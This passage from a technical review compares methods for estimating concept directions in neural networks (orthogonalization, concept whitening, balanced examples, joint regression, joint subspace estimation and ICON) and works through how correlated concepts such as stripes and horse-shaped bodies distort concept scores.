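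This result is consistent with the new vector no longer including facial hair, but an overcorrected vector, which removes moustaches, would give the same result on a clean-shaven face. A stricter test would add ties to portraits of men who already have moustaches and count how many moustaches disappear. The published comparison is also qualitative and shows only a few faces.

The other test has numbers and a known cause. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the CelebA portraits with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network could use the timestamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, which entangled the two artifacts. After training a VGG16 classifier, they suppressed activations along the timestamp vector and measured accuracy on two test sets:

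| Version of the classifier | Clean pictures | Timestamp on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Good | Poor |
| Corrected with the ordinary vector | Clearly worse | Slightly better than uncorrected |
| Corrected with the orthogonalized vector | Good | Good |

Erogullari and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 100 here. Heatmaps of the orthogonalized vector were more concentrated on the timestamp, while those of the ordinary vector also highlighted the box.

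The accuracy results are the most convincing in the paper, because the loss does not include accuracy after a correction. But they probably depend more on separating the timestamp from blond hair than from the box. The clean pictures contain no boxes, so removing a "box" direction should not lower accuracy on them much. If 15% of the portraits show blond hair, the mean-difference formula puts 0.84 of the blond direction into the timestamp vector, but only 0.4 of the box direction. Suppressing that vector removes much of the evidence the classifier needs. Since "blond hair" was among the labeled concepts, orthogonalization could remove it from the timestamp vector.

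Taking all the examples from one class is simpler and might also have worked, without assuming that any concept vectors are perpendicular. The experiment compares the orthogonalized vector only with the ordinary mean difference, so it doesn't show whether the penalty works better than choosing the examples more carefully.

Nor does low overlap by itself guarantee a good correction. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared 16 ways of computing concept vectors, though not the overlap penalty. They removed each concept's direction from a network's image representations and measured how much accuracy this cost on pictures without the concept, where ideally it should cost nothing. On CelebA, with a network called DINOv2 and a classifier for the label "male", the averages over 39 concepts included:

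| Method | Highest cosine with another concept | Accuracy change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| Weighting each neuron by how well it detects the concept | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The neuron-weighting vectors overlap as much as the mean differences but do far less damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that measures of the vectors, including overlap, don't predict the effects of removing them. The support vector machine had low overlap and did little damage without any penalty, which would make it a useful comparison for the timestamp test. But it removed the effect of a watermark added to photographs less completely than the mean difference did.

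### Concept whitening

An older approach changes the network instead of the vectors. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one of a network's normalisation layers with a module that works in two steps:

1. Whitening subtracts the average activation and rescales the space so that all coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across the data.
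2. A rotation lines up one coordinate axis with each chosen concept, so that pictures of airplanes, for example, score as high as possible on the "airplane" axis. A rotation keeps the axes perpendicular and the coordinates uncorrelated.

The network trains on its ordinary task and updates the rotation after every 20 batches of pictures. An already trained network needs about one more pass over the data. On a scene-recognition task, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original for all four networks tested.

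Chen and colleagues also compared activations for pictures of seven kinds of object. The average cosine between activations for different kinds was 0.74 in a standard network and 0.05 (nearly perpendicular) with concept whitening. It was still about 0.74 in a network trained with an extra objective to classify the seven concepts, so learning to tell the concepts apart didn't make their activations perpendicular.

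The extra training is a drawback for an audit because it changes the model. The scores apply only to the whitened network, and the original may have relied on other concepts. Chen and colleagues intended whitening as a way to build interpretable networks, and the change is acceptable for that purpose.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* acknowledges that fully decorrelating a layer might be too strong a requirement, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" may be highly correlated in practice. In the two-concept example, if stripes and bodies correlate at 0.6 in the data, two axes that recorded them exactly would also correlate at 0.6. Whitening forces that correlation to 0, so at least one axis must record something else. Whitening the noise-free activations of the example set changes the effect of adding stripes from (1, 0) to (2.37, −0.79). Adding stripes now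 lowers the "body" axis by a third as much as it raises the "striped" axis. Further training can't remove the requirement that the axes be uncorrelated.

The "airplane" axis still seems to respond partly to sky. "Sky" had no axis of its own in that experiment, so nothing forced the "airplane" axis to exclude it. In an early layer, the pictures that scored highest on the axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. A photograph of a sunset ranked higher in later layers, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use skies to detect airplanes.

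Perpendicular directions in a whitened space are also weak evidence that concepts are unrelated. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* whitened language-model activations for mathematical structures and compared each structure with a more general one that includes it. The results imply that these pairs were nearly perpendicular despite their clear logical relationship, with a cosine of roughly 0.1, compared with 0.02 for unrelated structures.

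Chen and colleagues proposed a less strict version for future work. It would group concepts into broad, mutually uncorrelated topics and represent the concepts within each topic with several correlated axes. The matrix of dot products would then be block diagonal, with zeros between topics but not within them. Some methods that estimate several concepts together also use perpendicular subspaces of this kind. "Airplane" and "sky" could share a topic, so their axes would not have to be perpendicular. But stripes and horse-shaped bodies would probably also share a topic, and the analyst would still need another way to tell them apart.

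## Estimating several concept directions together

Orthogonalization assumes that the concept directions are at right angles, to make up for information missing from the example pictures. Pictures of striped shirts and brown horses provide that information, because each shows one concept without the other. With enough such pictures, an analyst can separate the vectors for "striped" and "horse-shaped body" whatever the angle between the model's own directions. To do this, the analyst can either choose the example pictures differently or estimate both vectors in one regression.

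### Balancing the example set

The coefficient of u2 in the mean-difference vector for "striped" is P(c2 | c1) − P(c2 | not c1), which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the two-concept example. If the analyst keeps only 10 pictures each of zebras, striped shirts, brown horses and teapots, bodies appear in half of the striped pictures and half of the plain ones, so the coefficient is zero and the vector is u1. Any equal shares give the same result, such as bodies in 80% of both groups.

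Training within a single class is a special case: if every picture shows a horse-like animal, both shares are 100%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that this approach requires at least one class with examples both with and without the concept. One of the two kinds can be scarce. In half of the study's artificially skewed datasets, an irrelevant feature such as a bold watermark appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. With 800 training images, that left 8 for each of the two rare combinations of class and feature.

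A vector based on 8 pictures is very noisy. Imagine the two-concept example with 392 zebras, 8 striped shirts, 8 brown horses and 392 teapots, in a layer with 512 dimensions and noise variance 0.25 in each:

| Pictures used for the "striped" vector | Amount of u2 in the vector, apart from noise | Expected cosine with u1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Zebras and brown horses only | 0 | 0.24 |

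The within-class vector has no systematic tilt, but noise puts it further from the true direction than the tilted vector. An analyst can notice this noise by repeating the estimate with new pictures. Repetition does not reveal the tilt, because it is the same every time.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, illustrate balancing with a text-to-image generator. They computed an "age" vector from pairs of prompts in which the young person was a woman and the old person a man. Moving along this vector changed the pictured person's gender as well as their age. Prompts about a "young person" and an "old person" gave a cleaner edit. But in this second version they also averaged over only the words "young" and "old", so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from balancing.

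As in the earlier examples, balancing removes only the overlap that the example set creates, and any overlap between the model's own directions remains.

### Regressing the activations on all the labels

Balancing by discarding pictures leaves only 40 of the 100 pictures in the two-concept example, and it becomes harder with every further concept. Joint regression keeps all the pictures and adjusts for the imbalance. It gives each concept one vector, chosen so that the vectors of the concepts present in a picture add up as closely as possible to the picture's activations.

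Let Y be a table of labels with one row per picture and one column per concept, and let Z hold the activations, again with one row per picture. Subtract the average from every column of both. Zhou and Gerych then compute the vectors as the rows of

B = (YᵀY/n + α·I)⁻¹ · YᵀZ/n

where n is the number of pictures and I is the identity matrix. The number α is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the vectors a little and keeps the matrix inverse stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated. Each row of B estimates a partial effect, meaning the change in activations that goes with one concept while the other labelled concepts stay fixed.

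In the two-concept example, each label has variance 0.25 and the two labels have covariance 0.15. With α = 0,

B = [0.25, 0.15; 0.15, 0.25]⁻¹ · [0.25, 0.15; 0.15, 0.25] = [1, 0; 0, 1]

The rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are u1 and u2. Dividing the first row of the right-hand matrix, (0.25, 0.15), by the variance of the "striped" label gives the mean-difference vector, (1, 0.6). The regression instead multiplies by the inverse of the whole covariance matrix, which also removes the part that came from the body.

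The calculation doesn't use the fact that u1 and u2 are perpendicular. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with the labels still correlated at 0.6, the right-hand matrix becomes [0.34, 0.12; 0.30, 0.20]. The first row of B is then

6.25·(0.34, 0.12) − 3.75·(0.30, 0.20) = (1, 0)

and the second is (0.6, 0.8). The next table compares three methods on a model that uses only the body, for which the correct derivative along "striped" is 0:

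| Method | Cosine, true value 0 | Derivative for stripes | Cosine, true value 0.6 | Derivative for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Joint regression | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only joint regression is right in both cases, because it removes the overlap due to the example set and keeps the overlap due to the model.

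Each concept's direction is adjusted for the other concepts only because the regression here predicts the activations from all the labels together. If it predicted the labels from the activations instead, fitting least-squares classifiers for all the concepts at once would give the same weights as fitting them one at a time.

The ridge penalty restores some of the tilt. With the α of 0.01 that Zhou and Gerych use, the "striped" vector in the perpendicular case is (0.94, 0.03). As α grows, its direction approaches that of the mean difference. A tilt of 0.03 is harmless for most purposes, but TCAV counts only signs, so with enough pictures a model that uses only the body would again give stripes a score of 1. An analyst who wants TCAV scores should use no penalty if the data allow it, and check the size of the derivative either way.

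Joint regression also assumes that the effects of concepts on the activations add up. If stripes change the activations more on a horse than on a shirt, no single vector describes the effect of stripes. The regression returns a weighted average of the two changes, with weights that depend on how many pictures of each kind the example set contains. In the two-concept example, the weights happen to be equal.

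### The price in variance

Only pictures that show one concept without the other help to separate the two. As the correlation rises, they become rarer and the estimate gets noisier. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives the exact cost for least squares. Compared with a regression on concept k alone, and with the same noise, the variance of its estimated coefficient grows by the factor

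1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in concept k's label that the other labels explain. Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. With two concepts, R² is the squared correlation r². For 100 pictures and noise variance 0.25:

| Correlation r | Pictures that show only one concept | Variance factor | Typical error in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.10 |
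| 0.6 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 12.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

At a correlation of 0.6, the regression on all 100 pictures is as precise as one on a balanced set of 64, whereas discarding pictures to balance the set leaves only 40. At 0.9, the regression needs 5.3 times as many pictures to reach the precision it would have with uncorrelated labels. At 1, the labels are identical, and any vector for stripes fits the data equally well if the vector for bodies changes to keep their sum the same. A ridge penalty still produces an answer, but it splits the joint effect equally between the two concepts.

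*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a factor above 10 indicates a severe problem. With two concepts, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. With more concepts, the factor can be large even though no pair is strongly correlated. For example, if each picture shows a single object that is red, green or blue, each pair of colour labels has a correlation of only −0.5. But the three labels always add up to 1, so any two determine the third and the factor is infinite. A ridge regression then measures each colour relative to the average of all three. If the model represents the colours by perpendicular directions of equal length, the estimated vectors have a cosine of −0.5, just as the mean differences did. Joint regression therefore can't show whether the model itself represents the colours as opposites.

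Labelling more concepts reduces confounding, but it can also increase the variance of the estimated directions. *Two seemingly paradoxical results in linear models* (2019) describes how each added variable can bring the model closer to the truth but never lowers the variance inflation factor. Suppose an analyst adds the label "zebra" to "striped" and "horse-shaped body". Among pictures with a horse-shaped body, "zebra" and "striped" are the same label, so only the striped shirts and teapots still provide information about stripes. The inflation factor for "striped" rises from 1.6 to 3.1. In this example, the third label adds variance without reducing confounding, because the two original labels already account for all the systematic variation in the activations.

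### Joint regression with 256 concepts

Zhou and Gerych tested joint regression on THINGS, a collection of photographs of objects. They had a language model compile 256 visual concepts and then answer yes or no for every concept on every image. The second step is essential because the model missed most properties when it listed them freely. It named 8.2 per training image on average, compared with 22.5 when it had to judge all 256 concepts. A regression on the free lists would have treated the missed properties as absent.

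The images passed through a fixed image-text model and then through an adapter, a small network with two layers that outputs 256 numbers. Zhou and Gerych measured the root-mean-square cosine between the concept vectors at this output:

| Adapter training | Estimator | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Match images with captions | Mean difference | 0.171 |
| Match images with captions | Joint regression | 0.111 |
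| Also separate the mean-difference vectors | Joint regression | 0.109 |
| Also separate the joint-regression vectors | Joint regression | 0.057 |

The top two rows use the same adapter, so the fall from 0.171 to 0.111 is due to the estimator alone. This is the cleanest evidence here that co-occurrence in ordinary photographs inflates the overlap between concept vectors. The remaining 0.111 is well above the overlap of about 0.06 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions. This suggests that the space contains some real overlap, though estimation noise and unlabelled concepts could also contribute.

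The third row shows the risk of orthogonalizing tilted vectors. Training the adapter to make the mean-difference vectors perpendicular left the overlap between partial effects almost unchanged and made the partial effects less useful. Zhou and Gerych added up the vectors of ten attributes of an object and used the sum to search for its picture among 278 candidates. The right picture was among the top five in 51.8% of searches with this training, 57.5% without it, and 72.8% when the training separated the partial effects instead.

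Changing the estimator but keeping the same adapter hardly affected this search, which succeeded in 57.2% of cases when it used mean differences. So a cleaner description of each concept did not by itself make the concepts easier to combine.

Detection was worse with the full method, which had an average AUROC of 0.868 on test images across 174 of the concepts, compared with 0.907 for mean differences. Some loss is expected, because tilted vectors score better when concepts are correlated in the test images. But the comparison changes the adapter as well as the estimator, and the test set wasn't balanced, so some of the loss could reflect poorer vectors.

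Joint regression leaves the activations unchanged, so an audit can use it to describe any existing model. A trained adapter changes the activation space, much as concept whitening does, so the overlap of 0.057 describes the adapter's output and not the underlying image-text model.

The method also depends on accurate labels, and Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that theirs may contain the language model's mistakes. Even a small share of mistakes matters. If a random 10% of the "horse-shaped body" labels in the two-concept example are wrong, the regression can adjust only for the recorded label, not for the body itself. The "striped" vector then becomes (1, 0.28), which has nearly half of the original tilt of 0.6.

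### Joint subspace estimation

A concept may occupy several directions instead of one. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this case. It aims to remove a "spurious" concept, such as the background of a picture, from a network's last layer without damaging the "main-task" concept, such as the kind of bird. Earlier methods estimated only the spurious concept. When birds and backgrounds are correlated, the resulting vector partly encodes the kind of bird, so removing it also removes some information about the bird.

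The method estimates both concepts together by fitting two logistic regressions, which predict the probability of a label from the activations. They minimise

loss(spurious label, w_sp) + loss(main-task label, w_mt), subject to w_sp · w_mt = 0

where w_sp and w_mt are the weights of the two regressions. The constraint is the only link between them. In the two-concept example with equal noise in both coordinates, symmetry makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) the natural solution, whereas separate classifiers would lean towards each other.

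One pair of vectors may not be enough, so a nested loop repeats the estimate:

1. Fit the two regressions under the constraint.
2. If the main-task vector passes two tests, remove its direction from the activations and return to step 1. Continue until no main-task vector passes.
3. Take the latest spurious vector, which is now perpendicular to every main-task direction found so far. If it passes the same tests for its own label, store it and remove it from the original activations.
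4. Start again at step 1 with what is left, and stop when the spurious vector fails.

One test checks whether the activations along a concept's vector predict that concept's label better than always guessing the more common answer. The other checks whether they predict that label better than they predict the other concept's label. Both tests give equal weight to the four combinations of labels, so the common combinations don't dominate. The second test is new, and it stops the procedure from labelling a direction "background" when the direction predicts the bird better.

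Holstege and colleagues tested the method by removing the spurious concept, training a new linear classifier for the main task, and measuring accuracy on data without the correlation. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst of the four label combinations, at the strongest correlation they tried:

| Method | Artificial data | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 68.4 | 72.4 | 49.7 |
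| Repeated removal of the spurious classifier's vector | 47.1 | 71.8 | 48.1 |
| Removal of all linear information about the spurious label | 51.0 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| Joint subspace estimation | 80.3 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| Joint subspace estimation, uncorrelated training data | 82.0 | 87.6 | 81.4 |

The artificial data had 20 dimensions, one of which represented each of the two concepts, and the concepts had a correlation of 0.9. Waterbirds consists of pictures of water birds and land birds, and the background matched the bird in 90% of the training pictures. On both datasets, joint estimation did as well or nearly as well as training on uncorrelated data, while methods that use only the spurious label often did worse than no removal.

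Joint estimation did worse on the sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end. It lost 18 percentage points compared with uncorrelated training data, and one older method did better. Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT, the language model they used, learned overlapping directions for the two concepts when it was trained on the correlated sentences.

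Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a "clean" BERT model only on pairs without exclamation marks, so it should not have learned to use them. They then estimated the spurious directions from data in which exclamation marks and contradiction were correlated, and removed them. This should not reduce the clean model's accuracy, and with joint estimation it didn't. With the other methods, accuracy fell more as the correlation grew stronger. Joint estimation therefore worked much better on the same kind of sentences when the model itself had not learned from the correlation.

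Like orthogonalization, the perpendicularity constraint causes errors when the true directions are not perpendicular. When the true directions in the artificial data were 75 degrees apart, the method still found perpendicular ones, so it removed a little of the main-task concept and left a little of the spurious one. It still outperformed the alternatives, but the errors could be larger where the concepts overlap more. Strong correlations combined with small samples also made the two concepts harder to separate, much as variance inflation does in a joint regression.

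These results are about removing concepts and don't carry over directly to concept scores. The vectors are classifier weights, so if the true directions overlap, a directional derivative along one of the vectors can have the wrong sign.

Joint estimation also leaves clues about the removed concept. In the two-concept example, removing (0, 1) eliminates the effect of a body, but a classifier can still guess from the stripes that a picture probably shows a body. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) therefore proposed a different method, SPLICE, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. SPLICE prevents any linear classifier from predicting the spurious label and leaves the covariance between the activations and the main-task label unchanged.

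That guarantee is useful for fairness, but preserving a concept's covariance with the activations does not preserve its partial effect. In the two-concept example, using SPLICE to remove bodies and protect stripes deletes the tilted vector (0.6, 1) and preserves (1, 0.6). Adding a body alone then moves the activations by (−0.94, −0.56), which a stripe detector would register as fewer stripes. The covariance between the activations and the body label is zero only because this negative effect cancels the positive covariance that comes from stripes being correlated with bodies.

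### Using the class label to correct concept labels

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) addresses hidden influences that have no labels. In one example, an annotator marked the back and tail of a cormorant, a dark seabird, as definitely green because of the colours and reflections in the photograph. A "green back" vector estimated from such labels would partly encode the lighting.

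Their remedy comes from a technique in economics called instrumental variables. It needs a third quantity that is related to the concept but not to the hidden influence, and Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label, here the bird's species. The procedure has two stages:

1. Replace each picture's concept label with the average label for its class. If few birds of a species have green backs, every picture of that species gets a low value.
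2. Estimate the concept from the images using these averages as the target.

If each kind of lighting is equally common for all species, the effect of lighting averages out when concept labels are averaged within each species. Bahadori and Heckerman used these class averages as training targets for networks that first predict concepts from an image and then the class from the concepts. With 200 bird species and 312 concepts, the correct species was among the network's top five predictions for 49.3% of test images, up from 39.5%. The agreement between predicted concepts and class averages also rose, from 0.41 to 0.51, but this is weak evidence because the networks were trained to predict those averages. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels for TCAV as well, but did not test this.

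The method assumes that the hidden influence is independent of the class. In simulations, more data didn't remove the bias from ordinary estimates, but the corrected estimates approached the truth if the hidden influence also acted in directions perpendicular to those of the class. When it didn't, the correction still helped, but the estimates remained far from perfect.

Correlated concepts usually violate the independence assumption. For example, a horse-shaped body is not independent of the class "zebra", since every zebra has one. Suppose the only classes in the two-concept example are "zebra" and "other". The average label for "striped" is 1 among zebras and 1/6 among the other 60 pictures. The averages for "horse-shaped body" are the same, so both concepts get the vector (1, 1), and the cosine between them rises from 0.88 to 1. If each of the four kinds of picture has its own class,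 the averages equal the original labels and the vectors don't change. The method cannot separate two concepts that define a class together, though it can correct for lighting that misleads annotators.

### Concepts without labels

Balancing and joint regression can adjust only for concepts that someone has labelled, as Zhou and Gerych point out about their own method. Take grass again, and suppose that it has a third direction in the model, perpendicular to the other two, and appears in the following shares of pictures:

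| | Horse-shaped body | No such body |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 80% | 30% |
| Not striped | 60% | 10% |

With labels for stripes and bodies only, the joint regression gives (1, 0, 0.2) as the "striped" vector, where the last coordinate is grass. A set balanced for bodies gives the same vector. For a model that uses only grass, the derivative along this vector is 0.20 and the TCAV score for "striped" is 1.

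Joint subspace estimation has the same gap. It uses only two labels, so grass can enter a concept's vector if it helps to predict that concept's label. Bahadori and Heckerman's class averages account for hidden influences, but not for grass, because grass is more common in pictures of zebras than in pictures of teapots.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Topic, writing style and length can contribute to a mean difference, and some imbalance can remain even after explicit balancing. An analyst who suspects grass can label it, and the regression will then remove its contribution. But neither the regression's fit nor the cosine between the two estimated vectors shows that grass is the missing concept.

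## Dividing a layer's variance among correlated concepts

Rane and colleagues designed ICON ("Independent Canonical Concepts") to measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome (the label that the model learned to predict). Unlike the methods so far, it does not look for a direction that stands for a concept such as "striped". It produces percentages that add up to 100, including a share that none of the labels explains. This unexplained share may indicate that a concept is missing, such as the grass in the previous example.

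### The variance that two concepts share

Take the two-concept example with noise variance 0.25 in each of its two coordinates. Each label contributes another 0.25, so the total variance is 1. The "striped" label alone explains

0.25 × (1² + 0.6²) = 0.34

or 34% of the total, because striped pictures also contain more bodies. The body label alone explains 34% too. But the two labels together explain only 50%, so 18% is variance that either label could explain.

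Three classical measures treat this 18% differently:

| Measure | What a concept gets credit for | Stripes | Body | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | What it explains alone | 34% | 34% | 68% |
| Partial R² | What it adds to all the other concepts | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| Shapley R² | What it adds on average, over every order of entering the concepts | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Marginal R² counts the variance that two correlated concepts share twice, partial R² leaves it out, and Shapley R² splits it equally. The data don't determine which treatment is right. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviewed many such measures and predicted that statisticians will never agree on a unique division when variables are correlated.

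### How ICON divides it

ICON gives the shared part to whichever concept contributes most. It works as follows:

1. Put the activations in a table H and the labels in a table C, with one row per picture. C includes the outcome as well as the concepts. Standardise every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the activations, H·u, and a weighted sum of the labels, C·v, with the largest possible covariance. The weight vectors u and v have length 1.
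3. Subtract from each table what its weighted sum accounts for, and repeat step 2 on the remainder. Stop when a new pair of sums explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, rank the labels by their squared weights in v. Enter them in that order into a regression that predicts H·u, and credit each label with the variance it adds to the labels before it.
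5. Convert the credits into shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over all pairs. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

Steps 2 and 3 are partial least squares, a standard method for tables with many correlated columns. Step 4 is the sequential allocation, which statisticians call Type I sums of squares.

In the example, leaving out the outcome, the first pair is the sum of stripes and body, and the second is their difference. Both labels have equal weights because the example is symmetrical. Suppose that chance variation in the sample tips the first pair slightly towards stripes. The second pair then tips towards the body, because successive weight vectors are perpendicular:

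| Pair | Enters first | Credit to stripes | Credit to body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes + body | Stripes | 32% | 8% |
| Stripes − body | Body | 8% | 2% |
| Total | | 40% | 10% |

The other 50% is noise and appears as the unexplained share. Although stripes and bodies move the activations equally far, ICON attributes four times as much variance to stripes as to bodies. The body's share is even smaller than the 16% that only the body label can explain. If the weights had happened to favor the body instead, the two percentages would have been swapped.

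### A simulation with known answers

This matters less if the correlated concepts in an audit are mostly bystanders that the model doesn't represent. Rane and colleagues tested that situation with ToyBrains, a program that draws small brain-like pictures from 16 attributes, such as the position and colour of a shape. They defined 100 concepts:

- Two were confounders, which influenced both the picture and the outcome.
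- Thirteen influenced only the picture.
- Three influenced only the outcome.
- Sixty influenced neither, but had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that influenced the picture.
- Twenty-two were unrelated to everything else.

They trained 90 networks, using six versions of the causal relationships, five layer sizes and three random starts. For each audit, they gave every method 500 pictures and the labels for 30 concepts.

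The correct importance of a concept z came from intervening on it in the program that generated the pictures:

true share = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H)

This is the variance in the layer that comes from changing z while the other causes vary as usual. It is exactly zero for the 85 concepts that don't influence the picture.

Rane and colleagues scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the true shares. An error of 0.34 means 34% of the credit went to the wrong concepts.

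| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer tested | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second hidden layer tested | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON's advantage came largely from giving little importance to irrelevant concepts, even when they were correlated with a real cause. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The factor was 8 to 16 for marginal R² and only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. With partial R² and regression coefficients, importance didn't grow with the correlation either, but even at a correlation of 0 it was 3 to 7 times as high as with ICON.

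The small sample probably made partial R² less accurate. In a regression on 500 pictures, a useless label still explains about 1/500 of the variance by chance, and these amounts add up over many labels and neurons. ICON discards most of this noise by stopping after the main pairs. Its error levelled off at about 250 pictures, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the second hidden layer. An analyst with thousands of labelled pictures therefore has less reason to prefer ICON.

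The simulation also suits ICON's rule of giving all shared variance to the stronger contributor. The 15 concepts that influenced the picture were statistically independent, so when two concepts shared variance, at most one of them affected the picture, and the rule is usually correct. No network had to represent two correlated concepts that both influenced the picture, which is the case where the rule fails in the stripes example.

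### Artifacts in skin-cancer images

The clean skin-cancer model described earlier, which was trained on images without the microscope artifact, allows a similar test on real photographs. In all nine audits of that model, ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the artifact, while the linear probe attributed up to 12%.

A method that always returned zero would also pass this test, so the researchers trained nine models on images with the artifact in 10 to 90% of the melanomas. The accuracy that the models lost when the artifact was absent grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points, and ICON's score for the artifact at the output rose with it, from about 0% for the clean model to 43% for the most affected one. The researchers audited all the models on the same images, in which the artifact and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. ICON can therefore detect a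 shortcut when the correlation the model learned is much weaker in the audit data.

Both the clean model and one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas encoded it in their early layers, as expected for something visible in the image. The clean model filtered it out over the last few layers, while the other model carried it through to the output.

For the second false-positive test, Rane and colleagues added a timestamp to images that already had the microscope artifact. They audited the model trained with the microscope artifact in 40% of melanomas and no timestamps in any image. As the correlation between the two artifacts rose from 0.32 to 0.95, ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1%, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation. Mean-difference vectors gave the timestamp about 9%, and the score from classifier vectors ranged from 0.5% to 11% across versions of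 the images.

This result is less informative at the highest correlations. When two artifacts nearly always appear together, ICON gives almost all the credit to the stronger one, whether or not the model also uses the other. Testing ICON on a model trained to use both artifacts would show whether it can detect a second shortcut, but the experiments didn't include such a model.

### Two brain-scan audits

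Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to two networks whose true reliance on concepts was unknown. Both networks used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and the audits covered 30 concepts, such as income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

The first network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON assigned about 40% of the output's variance to sex and almost no additional variance to binge drinking. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, along with body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking.

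As a check, the researchers trained a new network on data in which men and women were equally likely to be binge drinkers. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. This supports the claim that sex was the main shortcut, but it doesn't rule out smaller contributions from the other concepts. The new network still did slightly better than guessing, and balancing the data would also have made any concept that differs between men and women less useful for prediction.

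The second network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to true age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and several other concepts.

To see which ranking was better, Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each, eight in all, and ran two further tests:

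- They drew a test group in which a concept no longer correlated with age, and a control group in which it did. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be larger in the first group.
- They tested whether the network's estimate was still related to a concept after accounting for true age and the other seven concepts.

The first test found no significant difference for any of six concepts, and the average change in error was at most 0.07 years. But the test was impossible to run for scan date and employment status, the top concepts in ICON's and the probe's rankings. For example, some age groups had no retired people.

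The second test detected only ICON's top three concepts: scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking. Neither test supported the three concepts that only the probe had ranked in its top five. That is decent evidence against the probe's ranking. It is weaker evidence for ICON's, because ICON and the second test should often agree, since they measure nearly the same thing, namely what a concept adds once age and the other concepts are known.

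### When the strongest contributor takes all

The effect of ICON's rule is easiest to see at an output that is a single number. Partial least squares then finds only one pair, and the concept with the strongest correlation with the output enters first. The table compares the rules for a noise-free output when stripes and bodies correlate at 0.6. Each cell gives the percentages for stripes and body:

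| Rule | Model uses only the body | Model uses both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 36 / 100 | 80 / 80 |
| Partial R² | 0 / 64 | 20 / 20 |
| Shapley R² | 18 / 82 | 50 / 50 |
| ICON | 0 / 100 | 80 / 20 or 20 / 80 |

ICON is exactly right for the first model. For the second, it assigns (1 + r)/2 of the variance to one concept and (1 − r)/2 to the other, where r is their correlation. At 0.95, the highest correlation in the timestamp test, the shares are 97.5% and 2.5%. An analyst would probably dismiss the concept with the 2.5% share, although changing it would affect the output as much as changing the other.

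Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention that suits screening, where it reduces false positives. Their software also records which concepts share each pair, so an analyst can see that "striped" and "horse-shaped body" could account for the same variance. But in the review they cite for the choice of convention, Grömping rejects sequential shares except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order. Grömping also warned in an earlier article, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, that letting the data select a single order can give quite arbitrary results.

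Shapley R² avoids this arbitrariness, but it gives a share of the variance to a variable that is absent from the model if that variable is correlated with one that is present. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this "Shapley's joke". With two variables, the share is r²/2, which gives the 18% in the table. Partial R² has the opposite problem. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows that two variables that both matter get zero if they are perfectly correlated, because neither explains any variance that the other doesn't.

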